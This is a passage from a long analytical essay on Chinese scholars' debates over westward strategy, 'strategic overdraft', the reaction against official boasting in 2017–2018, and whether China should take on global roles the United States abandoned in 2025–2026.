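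China made security commitments after the investment, at least as much to protect Xinjiang as to protect what it had invested. Lee cites reports that China paid for 11 border posts and a training centre on Tajikistan's frontier with Afghanistan, and that Chinese paramilitary police had been living at an outpost nearby since about 2016. China denies having forces there. According to The Washington Post, China invited Russian researchers to a closed meeting in 2017 to assure them that the outpost was only for counter-terrorism.

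The critics have the stronger argument about markets. According to Lee's table, China's trade with all five Central Asian states was about $39 billion in 2020, less than 1 percent of its foreign trade. In his 2015 article, Wang overstated China's trade with the east, claiming that it traded far more with the United States, Japan and South Korea than with all other countries combined. Those three accounted for roughly a quarter of its trade, but that is still far more than Central Asia could replace. Energy is the exception, because a pipeline from Turkmenistan avoids waters that the US Navy controls.

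India has been harder to accommodate than Russia. China's main road and rail plans in Pakistan cross the part of Kashmir that Pakistan holds and India claims, so India has refused to endorse the Belt and Road. Wang had said that conflict between major powers was unlikely in the regions to China's west, but in June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand on their disputed border, and at least 24 of them died. The fight arose from the border dispute, but it still showed that China had a rival with a large army to its west as well as to its east.

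### The Middle East

Yan Xuetong advised China to put its neighbourhood first, but ECFR's *Explaining China's Foreign Policy Reset* (2015) reports that he counted only its direct neighbours in Asia. He thought a "great periphery" that included the Middle East would expose China to "excessive expansion", the kind of overcommitment that other scholars call strategic overdraft. Jin Canrong, usually confident about China's prospects, agreed that the country could not yet provide stability and security there.

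Tian Wenlin, an analyst at CICIR, valued the region more highly. Writing after Xi visited Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran in January 2016, he placed it at the midpoint of the Belt and Road but still advised China not to get too involved. He warned that governments there might not last, the fighting might go on for years, and China could suffer from quarrels between other great powers.

Investment itself creates involvement, which is a difficulty for both Wang and Tian. If militants threaten engineers whom a Chinese company has sent to build a refinery, the engineers' families will expect the government to act. The government can then evacuate the engineers and lose the project, pay local forces to guard it, or send Chinese forces. China's $3 billion copper mine at Mes Aynak in Afghanistan was supposed to open in 2014 but had produced no copper by 2024.

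Wang had also assumed that the United States was leaving the region. It left Afghanistan in 2021 but stayed in the Gulf, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. China was the largest buyer of Iranian oil and had helped Iran and Saudi Arabia restore relations two years earlier, much as Wang had hoped. It condemned the bombing but did not come to Iran's defence.

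## Why do some scholars warn that China is taking on too much?

Wang Jisi wanted China to look west partly because influence seemed easier to gain there. Shi Yinhong, who had long urged the government to slow down, worried about the total burden of China's commitments abroad. By 2015 he was warning of "strategic overdraft", meaning that China was taking on commitments faster than its resources could sustain them. *Discussions in China Regarding Xi Jinping's Major Power Diplomacy* (Inoue, 2019) summarises the argument as China spending more while draining its existing "deposits".

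Since the start of the century, critics had applied Paul Kennedy's idea of "imperial overstretch" to the United States. Shi applied it to China, which was still rising. A rising power's income usually grows along with its commitments, so he had to show that China's spending was growing faster than its income.

### Two campaigns at once

In an April 2018 article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, Shi divided Xi Jinping's foreign policy into a "strategic military" campaign and a "strategic economic" one. From the Party congress of November 2012 until autumn 2014, China relied mainly on military means. It built up its forces faster, sent ships and aircraft further out, confronted Japan over the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands and took a hard line in the South China Sea. The government then shifted its emphasis to the economic campaign, which included the Belt and Road, the Asian Infrastructure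 Investment Bank, a trade corridor through Pakistan and exports of high-speed railways. Growth was slowing at home, and Chinese industry needed to sell abroad what it could no longer sell in China.

Shi objected that the military campaign continued as well. China enlarged several reefs in the Spratly Islands and put military facilities on them. In July 2016 a tribunal in The Hague rejected its claims in the South China Sea, and China responded with large naval exercises and combat air patrols. When South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system, Beijing turned against a government it had been on unusually good terms with a year earlier. Shi concluded that the supposed change of strategy looked more like an expansion, because China had not cut back anywhere to offset it. The two campaigns also worked against each other. For example, Vietnam is less likely to welcome a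 Chinese-built port if China is fortifying reefs that Vietnam claims.

Shi wrote that in about three and a half years China had opened or entrenched many new "fronts" and could not expect to settle any of them in the foreseeable future. Some would be very hard to leave. After the tribunal's ruling, a senior Chinese commander said that China would never stop building on the reefs because its core interests were at stake, including the Party's hold on power. After such a public statement, the government cannot easily trade the reefs away.

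Shi's financial argument is that the economy had been slowing for years, financial risks were rising, and the government could not put off spending on welfare and the environment. Meanwhile, it was spending much more on the armed forces and on expansion abroad, with little assurance of a good return. Shi overstated the problem when he wrote that state revenue was gradually falling. It was still growing in those years, though more slowly than before.

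Other countries' reactions add to the cost. Shi thought that the military campaign had strengthened the American "rebalance" to Asia, helped Japan's government loosen the limits on its armed forces, and encouraged America's Asian partners to cooperate with one another. If Japan buys missiles in response to Chinese warships, China has to spend more just to stay as safe as it was before. In a December 2025 essay, Shi wrote that Japan had decided to raise its defence budget from about 1 percent of output in 2021 to 2 percent by 2027, and had ordered 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles. He now blamed Japanese nationalism more than he had in 2018, and he also mentioned North Korea. If he is right about those causes, Chinese restraint would have prevented only part of the build-up.

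### Making the rise last

China did pull back for a while. It stopped major new island-building shortly before hosting the G20 summit in September 2016, and soon promised the Philippines more than $10 billion in trade and aid. Trump's election made Xi even more cautious, because Trump had threatened China's exports and questioned the American policy on Taiwan. In 2017 Chinese and Indian troops withdrew from a two-month standoff at Doklam in the Himalayas. Beijing also stopped letting THAAD hold up the rest of its relations with South Korea, giving up a policy that had produced no direct result in about a year and a half. This last case shows that China can abandon some commitments quite quickly when it has not tied them to sovereignty.

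Shi, who has translated the Prussian strategist Clausewitz into Chinese, explained the retreat with Clausewitz's idea of a "culminating point of victory". An attacker who goes beyond this point takes more than he can control, which Clausewitz compared to running into debt. Shi wanted China to delay reaching the point for as long as possible. He thought the Party was no less ambitious than before, and he expected it to work harder for a leading role in some areas of global governance, for economic and diplomatic advantage on the Asian mainland, and for military superiority in the waters nearest China.

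Shi's 2025 essay also emphasizes duration. He defines a successful rise as one that a country can sustain, and he looks for the conditions that durable great powers shared. They concentrated their effort, avoided having too many opponents at once, and kept confrontations from becoming too long or too frequent. They also acquired key allies and won one or two decisive contests, so he is not recommending passivity. He allows for local wars if China has absolutely no alternative.

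In the same essay, Shi offers Russia as a warning. He thinks Moscow cannot win the war in Ukraine. To keep fighting in Europe, Russia brought in North Korean troops, which worsened its confrontation with the United States, Japan and South Korea in Asia. He also describes Russia as sinking into economic dependence on China. Russia is an extreme case, since it launched a full-scale invasion with an economy far smaller than China's, but it shows how a commitment in one region can create enemies in another.

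### Prudence on the Belt and Road

Shi thought that the economic campaign could go wrong in the same way as the military one. ISEAS's *China's Asia Strategy* (2016) records his argument, at a seminar in Singapore that September, that China's experience with "strategic military" methods showed why the Belt and Road needed prudence. He was then a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. According to Inoue's summary of his 2015 article, Shi also warned that putting resources one-sidedly into the countries to China's west risked neglecting the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia, richer partners that had the technology China needed. Wang Jisi, by contrast, had seen an opening in the countries to the west.

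In July 2023 Shi made a longer list of recommendations, which Rudolf, in *China's New BRI Strategy*, introduced to English readers:

- A project may begin for geopolitical reasons, but it must eventually pay for itself, because China can no longer afford many that lose money.
- China should study what each partner needs and not assume that every country wants growth led by infrastructure.
- It should do more with developed countries, since the Global South cannot supply everything its future growth requires.
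- Only Taiwan and relations with the United States, including the arms competition, should have special priority. The Belt and Road, military cooperation with Russia and even the South China Sea disputes should come lower.

The last of these provides the kind of ranking that Wang Jisi had found missing in 2011. An official using it would cut a loss-making railway before a new submarine. Shi's restraint is therefore selective, because he would save money on roads and ports partly to keep up with the American military.

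Shi also advised officials to discuss the Belt and Road's strategic value mostly in private, to avoid alarming China's neighbours. Rudolf doubts that this would persuade India, and he is surely right, because India can see the Chinese road through Kashmir whatever officials in Beijing say. Shi was more convincing when he said that the territorial disputes themselves were holding back the maritime part of the programme. He did not say which dispute China should settle first.

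### Is China already overstretched?

In *Rethinking China's Rise* (2018), the political scientists Xiaoyu Pu and Chengli Wang surveyed the argument that Shi had helped to start. They define a state as strategically overstretched when the costs of maintaining its existing system exceed the benefits the system brings.

Suppose China's commitments abroad cost 80 a year and are worth 100, counting security and goodwill as well as money. China is not overstretched by this definition. If it then adds a naval base that costs 15 and is worth only 5, the base is a mistake, but the total benefits still exceed the total costs, by 105 to 95. A country can therefore make several bad commitments before it counts as overstretched.

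Shi's overdraft can come sooner, because it depends on whether a country can keep paying. A railway that costs 10 a year for ten years and then earns 15 a year for twenty is a good investment overall, but a government with disappointing revenue may run out of money or patience in year six. Two scholars can agree on every figure and disagree about building the railway, if one looks thirty years ahead and the other five.

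Most of the scholars whom Pu and Wang studied agreed that policymakers should pay more attention to overstretch. They disagreed about how far China already suffered from it, because they differed on the goals of Chinese strategy, how to achieve them and how long that would take. In another article, Pu found them divided even on whether China should eventually seek to be a superpower, and those who want that status will accept commitments that others consider wasteful.

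Some scholars regarded the West's troubles as an opportunity for China. On this view, caution is also risky, because the opportunity may not come again. There is a good economic case that China could manage the burden. Outside estimates usually put its military spending at less than 2 percent of output, compared with more than 3 percent for the United States. Much of the Belt and Road money consisted of loans, and a large part of it paid Chinese builders who would otherwise have been short of work. New lending to foreign governments by China's state policy banks also fell steeply after 2016, so Beijing could reduce at least this kind of commitment, though it could not so easily recover what it had already lent.

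These figures are better evidence against Shi's point about money than against his point about opponents, because a country that can afford all its warships could still end up worse off if other states form alliances in response.

Yan Xuetong wants China to lead and thinks it should have allies, but in August 2017 he warned in Global Times against moving too fast. He argued that China's goals in each field should match its strength in that field. China was further behind the United States in military power than in economic power, so he said it should accept less responsibility for the world's security than for its economy, and no more than the United States did in either. He repeated his advice to put East Asia first, arguing that the same effort would bring only a "limited harvest" in Europe, Africa, the Middle East or Latin America. In his view, the United States had made too many promises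 in regions of secondary importance and had gained too little from them.

He also advised that a rising power should make some breakthroughs, then pause to consolidate its gains. He told readers to remember the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt from 1958 to industrialise at top speed, which ended in a famine that killed tens of millions of people. It was a strong comparison to print in a Party-owned newspaper while officials were celebrating the Belt and Road.

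Yan and Shi both called for restraint, but they would have used the freed resources differently. Yan would have moved them into China's neighbourhood to win followers there. Shi saw most of the risky fronts in that same region, so he might still have considered China overextended if it had followed Yan's advice.

Pu and Wang noticed that Chinese foreign policy became more moderate as the cautious voices emerged, though they did not claim that the scholars had fundamentally changed it. Shi's account suggests other causes: slower growth, a friendlier president in the Philippines and fear of Trump. Some of these probably made scholars more cautious as well.

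### The reaction against boasting

From 2016, officials and state media increasingly talked about a "China solution" to the world's problems. Objections followed in 2017, some from people with solid Party credentials. Kelly described three of them in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

Zheng Yongnian wrote in May 2017 that many Chinese believed it was time for China to replace the United States in writing the world's rules. He replied that American rules had worked because American power backed them. He argued that China could not yet supply enough public goods, and that countries in its region were used to American ones and tended to distrust China's. He thought China should, for now, work out rules with others and keep developing.

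Huang Renwei, a social scientist in Shanghai, said that China "absolutely cannot" act as the leader of globalisation. He thought the burden too heavy, because China would have to honour any pledge it made, whatever happened. He made an exception for the Paris climate agreement because China needed to burn less coal for its own people's health.

Luo Jianbo of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, was the most scathing. He mocked the idea of China as "saviour of the world" and the public excitement at seeing foreign leaders walk up a long red carpet to shake hands with their hosts. Like Yan, he was reminded of the Great Leap Forward, when officials boasted that China would soon overtake Britain.

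In 2018 the state itself began to rein in the boasting. *Amazing China*, a state-funded documentary about the country's achievements under Xi, opened in March, but the Party's propaganda department ordered cinemas to stop showing it in mid-April, according to Davies's *Talking (Up) Power*. The film had praised the telecoms company ZTE, and on 16 April the United States banned ZTE from buying American components, which halted its main business within a day. In early July People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran three articles against boastful writing. In a commentary reported in the South China Morning Post's *US 'so scared' of China's progress?*, the paper wrote, "Arrogance won't make a country powerful." Online critics replied that the Party's propagandists had done most of the boasting themselves.

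The economist Hu Angang of Tsinghua University became the main target of criticism. He had claimed since 2017 that China had overtaken the United States in economic and technological strength. Tsinghua graduates wrote an open letter demanding his dismissal, and Asia Times reported that more than 500 had agreed to sign. The graduates feared he was misleading China's leaders and frightening other countries. Huang's article *China's social media users call for sacking of 'triumphalist' academic* treated the letter as part of a wider movement against hype.

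Not all of these people necessarily support restraint, since someone can object to a boast without objecting to the ambition behind it. Davies quotes instructions that the propaganda department sent to the media on 29 June. The department forbade any mention of "Made in China 2025", the government's plan to lead the world in advanced industries, and told editors to show no "hesitation or softness" in the trade war. The government had changed its publicity, but the instructions contain no sign that it had given up the plan.

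Hayward (2018), in *Is Hu Angang Really an Ultra-nationalist?*, goes further and suggests that Hu's critics were the hawks. She notes that the letter quoted the ancient strategist Sun Tzu on knowing the enemy, and that a Global Times editorial criticising Hu ended with a call to unite against hegemonism. Hu had long supported cooperation with the United States. In the 2017 article that made his claim, he listed America's military interventions and heavy defence spending as mistakes from which a rising China should learn. If China was already ahead, it had less reason to fear the United States and less reason to arm. Hayward had worked for Hu for three years and offers this as her own suspicion, so her account of his motives needs some caution. But the text of his article supports her, and a claim that China is strong can be used to argue for or against a hawkish policy.

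Others in 2018 did attack the policy itself. In July Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua, complained that the government was spending heavily on foreign aid and extravagant conferences while problems at home went unsolved. In September Deng Pufang, Deng Xiaoping's eldest son, gave a speech with Xi in the audience, calling for "a clear head" and for plans based on China's real conditions. Inoue takes this as a call to return to Deng Xiaoping's low-profile diplomacy, and notes that the speech soon disappeared from the website of the organisation Deng Pufang headed. He adds that such criticism may have made a retreat harder, because giving up the ambitious diplomacy Xi had personally led would now look like a concession to his opponents. The New York Times (2018) quoted an observer who thought it too early to tell whether such criticism could constrain the leadership.

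### Li Wei's "Dutch trap"

By 2026 the worry was more about Chinese companies' foreign expansion than about diplomats' promises. Slow demand at home and tariffs abroad were pushing companies to build factories overseas. Sinification's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), a digest of Chinese policy writing, summarises a July article by Li Wei, a deputy dean at Renmin University, in the business magazine Caijing. Li asked who would protect these companies and warned of a "Dutch trap", in which a country's commerce spreads further than its power to protect its property, people and trade routes.

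In the mid-seventeenth century, the Dutch Republic had Europe's largest merchant fleet but fewer than two million people. England passed laws to shut Dutch ships out of its trade and fought three wars against the republic between 1652 and 1674, and France invaded it in 1672. The republic survived but lost its lead. China is not too small, so the comparison applies only to the gap between its overseas commerce and its ability to protect it. China has one acknowledged military base overseas, while its companies work in nearly every country.

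Shi would drop commitments to save money, while Li wants a strong system for protecting China's interests abroad, which would cost more and could lead to more commitments. If Chinese guards protect a mine, the next company will want guards too, and neighbouring countries may see the guards as soldiers.

Military protection may not work in any case. The digest also summarises Tang Zhichao of CASS, who wrote after the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 that US forces had failed to protect their partners or control the Strait of Hormuz. A much smaller Chinese force could hardly have done better. In Latin America, Panama declined to renew its Belt and Road agreement, and China lost a port concession as the region's governments moved closer to Washington. A navy is little use against losses of this kind. Li's other recommendation, that companies should aim for profits and not just sales,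 is cheaper and would at least leave them with less to lose for each dollar earned.

### Four reasons for holding back

Scholars who recommend restraint do so for at least four reasons, and these respond differently to a change in China's fortunes.

- **Cost.** Shi Yinhong thinks that China's commitments are outrunning its means. Faster growth or fewer commitments would answer him. Da Wei, who does not want China to take over the American role, has noted that even the United States is no longer willing to bear the costs of its hegemony.
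- **Backlash.** Yang Ping, editor of the journal Beijing Cultural Review, warned in July 2026 that Chinese investment and exports could destroy industries in the Global South, and that governments there would respond with protectionism and tighter control of their resources. Growth would not answer this objection and could strengthen it, because a richer China would export and invest more.
- **Timing.** Zheng Yongnian expects that China may one day write the rules, but not yet. In July 2026, nine years after his article on the subject, he was still telling readers that American decline would be slow and that China must not lull itself into a false sense of security.
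- **Principle.** Jin Canrong believes that China should practise a "kingly way" of restraint even when it is strong enough to do otherwise. In theory no increase in power would release China from this duty.

Most of these scholars combine several reasons. Yang also argues on moral grounds that China would betray its promises to poorer countries if it made them dependent. Yan's 2017 warning concerned both cost and timing. A change in circumstances may therefore address only some of a scholar's concerns. For instance, a lead in artificial intelligence might make commitments cheaper without making them any more welcome.

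The argument from principle ought to be the most durable, but in Jin's case it is the hardest to test. He thinks both foreigners and Chinese underestimate China's strength, and he describes American containment as a "good teacher" that is training the country for the world stage. His restraint is a promise about how China will behave once it has more power. Shi and Zheng, by contrast, ask for things the government could do now, such as cancelling a loss-making project or letting others help write a rule.

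## Should China take over the role the United States is giving up?

The case for restraint is easiest to make while another country supports the world order. Under Donald Trump, the United States has withdrawn some of that support. In 2025 he ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council and dismantled the American aid agency, USAID. Chinese scholars have since had to say whether China should provide any of this support instead.

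### Xi's "two guidances"

Trump's first term had already raised the question. On 17 February 2017, four weeks after Trump took office, Xi Jinping told a meeting on national security that China should guide the international community in building a more just world order and maintaining international security. Commentators call these aims the "two guidances". ChinaFile's *Is The Trump Era Really The Xi Era?* (2017) describes them as Xi's most assertive public statements up to then about China's part in shaping the international system.

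The official English version is milder. In Xi's *Keep Hold of the Strategic Initiative for Our National Security* (2021), China should "help guide" the world towards a just order and "urge" other countries to cooperate more on security. Each aim gets one sentence, in a text mostly about public order, industrial accidents, cyber security and the Party's control of security work. The published text gives only the main points of the speech, so Xi may have said more. But a leader announcing a bid to run the world would probably have given it more space. The verb "guide" was still in official use in June 2026, when a white paper from China's State Council Information Office included a chapter called "Guiding the Direction of Change Towards a Bright Future".

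The people ChinaFile asked in 2017 interpreted the speech differently. Jean-Pierre Cabestan, a French political scientist, thought China now wanted to lead and expected others to follow. Chen Weihua, a China Daily columnist in Washington, said that China had no interest in leading alone and that the world needed collective leadership. Paul Haenle of the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in Beijing doubted that Trump had much to do with China's push for a larger role, because Xi had launched the Belt and Road and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank while Barack Obama was president.

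Shen Dingli of Fudan University welcomed a larger Chinese role but thought the world was not ready for an order centred on China. He also expected the United States to return to its traditional internationalism eventually. It did so for four years under Joe Biden, who rejoined the Paris climate agreement and kept the country in the World Health Organization, but Trump withdrew from both after returning to office.

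Wu Xinbo, Shen's colleague at Fudan, no longer expects America to return to its old role. In an interview with a foreign ministry magazine, translated in Pekingnology's *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026), he argued that America's retreat has continued under presidents of both parties. American elites used to agree that leading the world was worth it, and many of them now doubt it. Wu thinks Trump sped this up but did not cause it. If Wu is right, China has time to decide what it wants, because the United States will not resume its old role after the next election.

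### How fast is America declining?

Da Wei of Tsinghua said at a seminar in June 2026 that America's "global institutional hegemony" was ending and would be hard to restore, because countries were turning from liberalism towards nationalism and realism (Yang 2026, *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?*). But he said American national power was not declining and the "post-American era" had not arrived. In his view, Washington now led by coercion and deal-making. The United States loses its vote in a UN body when it leaves, but it can still cut foreign banks off from dollar payments.

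Da even thinks the United States may grow more powerful again. In an article that Sinification summarised in July, he argued that American power had grown sharply whenever the country opened a new frontier, first in territory, then in institutions, then in technology. Only the technological frontier is still open, but it alone could make the United States stronger without restoring the order it used to run.

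Wu Xinbo gives the most figures in *American Power*, a paper on how America's decline looks from China. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published it in September 2026. Wu (2026) writes that China's economy, at market exchange rates, grew from 11.9 percent of the size of America's in 2000 to 63.4 percent in 2025. The dollar's share of the world's currency reserves fell from over 70 percent in the early 2000s to 56 percent, and the US federal debt has passed $40 trillion. He concludes that the United States will remain the strongest country overall for the foreseeable future but can no longer dictate to other major powers.

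His first comparison leaves out what happened in between. China's economy reached about three-quarters of the size of America's in 2021 and has lost ground since, partly because American prices rose faster and the yuan weakened. America's lead has therefore shrunk since 2000 but grown since 2021. As Wu points out, China's economy has been the larger of the two since 2016 when measured by what money buys in each country. That measure is a better guide to how much China can produce at home than to what it can buy or fund abroad.

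Wu also cites Gallup polls from more than 130 countries and regions. At the end of 2025, median approval of China's leadership was 36 percent, against 31 percent for America's. A year earlier, the United States had led by 39 percent to 32. Two-thirds of that swing came from the fall in America's approval. Björn Jerdén, a Swedish analyst who took part in the ChinaFile exchange, had argued in 2017 that coercion and money cannot make a country a leader unless others accept it as one. By that standard, China has gained on the United States but has made only limited progress itself.

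Zheng Yongnian called underestimating the United States a potential "fatal mistake" in an interview that Chen (2026) reported in *Don't assume US decline will lead to its fall, warns Chinese scholar*. He thinks America is still a hegemon because no other country can take its place, and he cited the dollar, its armed forces and its edge in new technology. Da says American hegemony is ending, but he and Zheng mostly differ over what the word means. Da uses it for leadership through institutions that others accept, while Zheng uses it for being the strongest power and adds that American hegemony has turned from "constructive" to "destructive". Both expect the United States to remain the strongest power and treat other countries worse.

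Zhou Li does disagree with them about the facts. A former vice-minister of the Party's International Department, which handles relations with foreign political parties, he believes the American system is speeding up its own decline. His main evidence is the 2026 war with Iran. Military superiority and sanctions failed to produce the political result Washington wanted, and Pakistan and Qatar led the mediation. But the United States also failed to get what it wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan, and its economy still grew much larger between entering Afghanistan in 2001 and leaving in 2021. Zhou is more careful about what follows for China, warning that an advantage is not yet a winning position. He wants the country to repair weak points in its supply chains and achieve the technological breakthroughs set out in its new Five-Year Plan.

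Wang Wen and his colleagues at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute gave the most cheerful account in a late January 2026 report that sarcastically thanked Trump for his first year back in office. According to The Economist's *China thinks America is declining but still uniquely dangerous* (2026), they thanked him for driving away allies, making China look trustworthy, pushing China to innovate and showing that America was in its "imperial twilight". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the report triumphant. The first two thanks concern reputation and the third China's own efforts, so they are weak evidence that America has fewer resources than before. The Economist also cites Wang Jisi as saying that America's political troubles have not held back its economy or technology and that its bouts of polarisation tend to pass, which weakens the report's case.

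### After the seizure of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife in a night raid, hours after he had met senior Chinese diplomats. According to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission of the US Congress, China's representative told the UN Security Council that the raid was "unilateral, illegal, and bullying", but China did little else. In CSIS's *Chinese Assessment of China-Venezuela Relations*, Victoria Chonn Ching of the Atlantic Council notes that this limited response confused people who had expected more from what the two governments called an "all-weather strategic partnership".

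The raid did not fit the view that the United States was simply withdrawing from the world. Two weeks earlier, Wu had described American strategy as "overall retrenchment, selective expansion", in which Washington was reducing its burden in Europe and tightening its control over the Western Hemisphere, partly to free resources for Asia later.

Most Chinese commentators reacted cautiously, according to Sinification's *China's Policy and Intellectual Debates* (2026), a digest of that month's writing. A minority called for a firmer posture, most boldly Jin Canrong. He argued that China could not keep small and middle powers friendly through trade alone, because a government that fears for its survival will give in to Washington however much it sells to China. He therefore proposed that China offer security partnerships, though not open alliances.

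Yan Xuetong had long made a similar argument, that trade and loans do not change the nature of a relationship. Venezuela also shows the difficulty with this argument. China's one acknowledged overseas base is in Djibouti, on the far side of Africa from the Caribbean. If Beijing had guaranteed Maduro's safety and then failed to stop the helicopters, it would have lost more credibility than it did by promising nothing. A guarantee would be more plausible closer to home, but it would also be more likely to bring China into conflict with the United States there.

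Jin called his proposal a mixture of the kingly way and the way of the hegemon. The phrase echoes a Han emperor who told his Confucian heir in the first century BC that their dynasty had always combined the two. By July, Jin was recommending the kingly way instead of the hegemon's, which he attributed to the West. He may see no contradiction, since in July he was describing how China should "ultimately" behave.

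Other scholars wanted China to be firmer without taking on anyone's defence. They disagreed about what it should be firm about:

- **Zhao Hai** of CASS wanted China to go beyond strict non-interference and actively uphold the UN and international law.
- **Huang Jing**, a specialist on the United States, proposed cutting American access to Chinese supplies if Washington tried to push China out of South America. He also wanted sanctions on American companies that arm Taiwan.
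- **Jiang Shixue**, a Latin America specialist at Shanghai University, thought the raid had handed China the "moral high ground". He wanted to use it to build a new international order in cooperation with every country, the United States included, as the China-Global South Project reported in *U.S. Action Against Venezuela Spurs Blunt Debate Among Chinese Scholars* (2026).
- **Chen Wenling**, chief economist at a Beijing think tank, wanted red lines as clear as the one on Taiwan. In Sinification's *Chinese Debates on a Fragmenting Global Order* (2026), these cover Chinese investments abroad, trade with partners such as Venezuela and Iran, supply chains that Chinese companies have built, and access to international straits.

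Only some of this amounts to leadership. China would help every weak state by defending the rule against seizing foreign presidents, but punishing a country for taking over a Chinese-owned factory would mainly help the factory's owner. Chen's programme would make China more forceful while giving other states few reasons to follow it.

Zhang Weiwei, a nationalist commentator, suggested that China had an opening to "act decisively" on Taiwan if the moment came, because the United States was preoccupied with its own hemisphere. Xiao Gongqin, a retired historian, called this a dangerous misreading. Ni Feng of CASS was closer to Xiao. In Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, he described the American retreat as a "smokescreen" for a cheaper and longer war of attrition against China. If he and Wu are right that Washington is saving its strength, China does not have the opening Zhang described.

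Scholars who believe America is declining can therefore give opposite advice. The Economist reports that many Chinese scholars speak of "hegemonic anxiety", the idea that a hegemon losing its position is likely to lash out. They saw the raid on Caracas as a reason for caution, and think China should be more careful the faster America declines.

### What should China want?

Da Wei gave the plainest refusal to take over America's position, though he accepted some of the work that went with it. In a March 2026 interview, translated as Pekingnology's *Da Wei* (2026), he said that China did not seek to fill any "vacuum" left by the United States and could not do so on its own. He said it wanted to make the UN and other existing bodies work better. He also thought other countries were right to expect more from China. He wanted it to make "more substantive contributions" and to take a clear position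 when states used force too readily or endangered foreign leaders. American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader less than two weeks before the interview.

He also rejected a popular description of the world as "world minus one", in which all the other countries carry on together without the United States. The scholars Jin Canrong, Ding Yifan and Di Dongsheng had used the phrase in January. Da argued that the rest of the world was splitting and regrouping too, since Europe was negotiating trade deals with South America and India while quarrelling with both China and Russia. A united group of countries might want a new leader to replace the United States, but in Da's view they are forming several groups, with no single leading role to fill.

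The three scholars did not think China should take over the American role in its existing form. They said that if China simply replaced the United States, it would repeat American mistakes, and they admitted that China was not psychologically ready to lead. They proposed a system that would require both trade-surplus and trade-deficit countries to adjust. They considered it fair for foreigners to complain that China was following its own path in a way that left other countries without one.

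Da raised the same problem. China's trade surplus in 2025 was the largest any country had ever had, and he did not think it could last. Shrinking it is the most concrete sacrifice for leadership that anyone in the debate has named. China would have to buy more from abroad or sell less, and some of its factories would lose orders to factories in Indonesia or Brazil. John Maynard Keynes proposed a rule during the Second World War that would have pressed surplus countries to make this kind of adjustment, but the United States, which then had the largest surplus, rejected it. Xi's four global initiatives do not commit China to anything as painful.

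Wu Xinbo was more eager. In a July 2026 article, he called America's fading leadership a historic opening for China. He argued that the United States had once combined material power with progressive principles but lost its appeal by intervening militarily and relying on sanctions. Still, he said China could not govern the world with concepts alone, and that the four initiatives needed "real money", institutions and trained people. He wanted the buildings and staff to be ready if the UN ever moved its headquarters from New York to Shanghai.

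Wu and Da agree more than their tone suggests. Both would keep the UN at the centre, but they disagree about whether China should prepare to be its host and main supporter. An advantage of Wu's proposal is that outsiders can check whether China is following it, because governments publish budgets and international bodies publish staff lists. So far there is little sign that Beijing has taken it up. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution writes in *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus* that America's withdrawal has not made China more willing to take on responsibilities, and that China's foreign aid has stayed roughly flat.

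In April 2025, Shi Yinhong told NPR's Anthony Kuhn that what looked like opportunities for China were probably distractions, and that it lacked the money and public support to fill roles America had left, especially far from home. Xie Tao of Beijing Foreign Studies University, whom Kuhn (2025) also interviewed for *A 'beacon' or a 'roulette'?*, was more hopeful. He saw an "unprecedented opportunity" in the end of American aid programmes, though he too warned against promises China could not keep. Wang Jisi pointed to other limits in *Challenges to China's Global Leadership*, a talk published in January 2026. He said that China's social safety net was still thin and that the country needed more soft power and more contact with parts of the world other than the United States.

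Jin Canrong argues that China lacks the experience and institutions for global affairs because of its history. In his view, European powers learned to manage distant regions through centuries of colonial expansion, while Chinese dynasties governed a huge and varied society but stayed on the defensive outside East Asia. He also thinks China lacks confidence, which he blames on Qing rule, and compares the country to someone who has grown to 1.95 metres but still thinks he is 1.2 metres tall. Jin is probably right that China lacks experience, but his claim that the dynasties stayed on the defensive is harder to accept, given the Qing conquest of the Dzungars that Ge Zhaoguang had in mind.

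The same unreadiness helps to explain why Chinese scholars dislike the idea of a "G2", in which China and the United States would run the world together. Wu recalls that when Americans proposed it around 2008, they mainly wanted China's help in dealing with the aftermath of the financial crisis, and Beijing was unenthusiastic. Trump revived the term before he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025. Some American scholars told Wu that he meant only "Great Two" and that nobody should read much into it. Jin thinks China refuses partly because it fears being "praised to death", or flattered into taking on burdens that would ruin it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua sees a clash of principle, arguing that America builds regional order on exclusive alliances while China builds it on development that is open to all.

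Zheng Yongnian insists that nobody can yet replace the United States, but he wants China to take over a good part of what it used to stand for. He said in January that China should champion free trade and multilateralism, which America had abandoned. He expected China to inherit the Western-led order rather than set up a "separate kitchen". Feng Yujun of Peking University goes further, though few of his colleagues agree with him. He wants China to work with the European Union and Japan on the basis of universal values, which would mean reassessing its closeness to Russia.

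Scholars' views on how fast America is declining are therefore a poor guide to what they want China to do. Wang Wen celebrated the "imperial twilight", but Hass quotes him describing China's aims towards the United States as avoiding conflict, cooperating a little and preparing for long competition. Zheng is far less sure of the decline and wants China to do more for world order. New figures on growth or debt could settle some of the disagreement about America's decline, but Wu and Da could not use them to decide whether China should want the UN in Shanghai.

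### Would a patient rival say the same?

Wang Jisi made a similar distinction. The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025) reports his view that China and the United States could eventually reconcile disagreements over facts, such as China's growth rate, but that disagreements over intentions were far harder to bridge. He mentioned two influential American books, *The Hundred-Year Marathon* by Michael Pillsbury and *The Long Game* by Rush Doshi, which both argue that China means to displace the United States. Readers who accept that argument will not find Da Wei's denial reassuring, because a rival that planned to replace the United States in thirty years would also deny it today.

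Hass holds a moderate version of this view. He thinks China does not want a contest for supremacy and is content to gather power patiently until other countries recognise it as the leader of a new order. Some Chinese analysts' comments fit this account. Wang Haolan, a young researcher at the Asia Society Policy Institute in New York, told Kuhn that China would probably choose "tranquil waiting", and cited Napoleon's advice not to disturb an enemy who is making a mistake.

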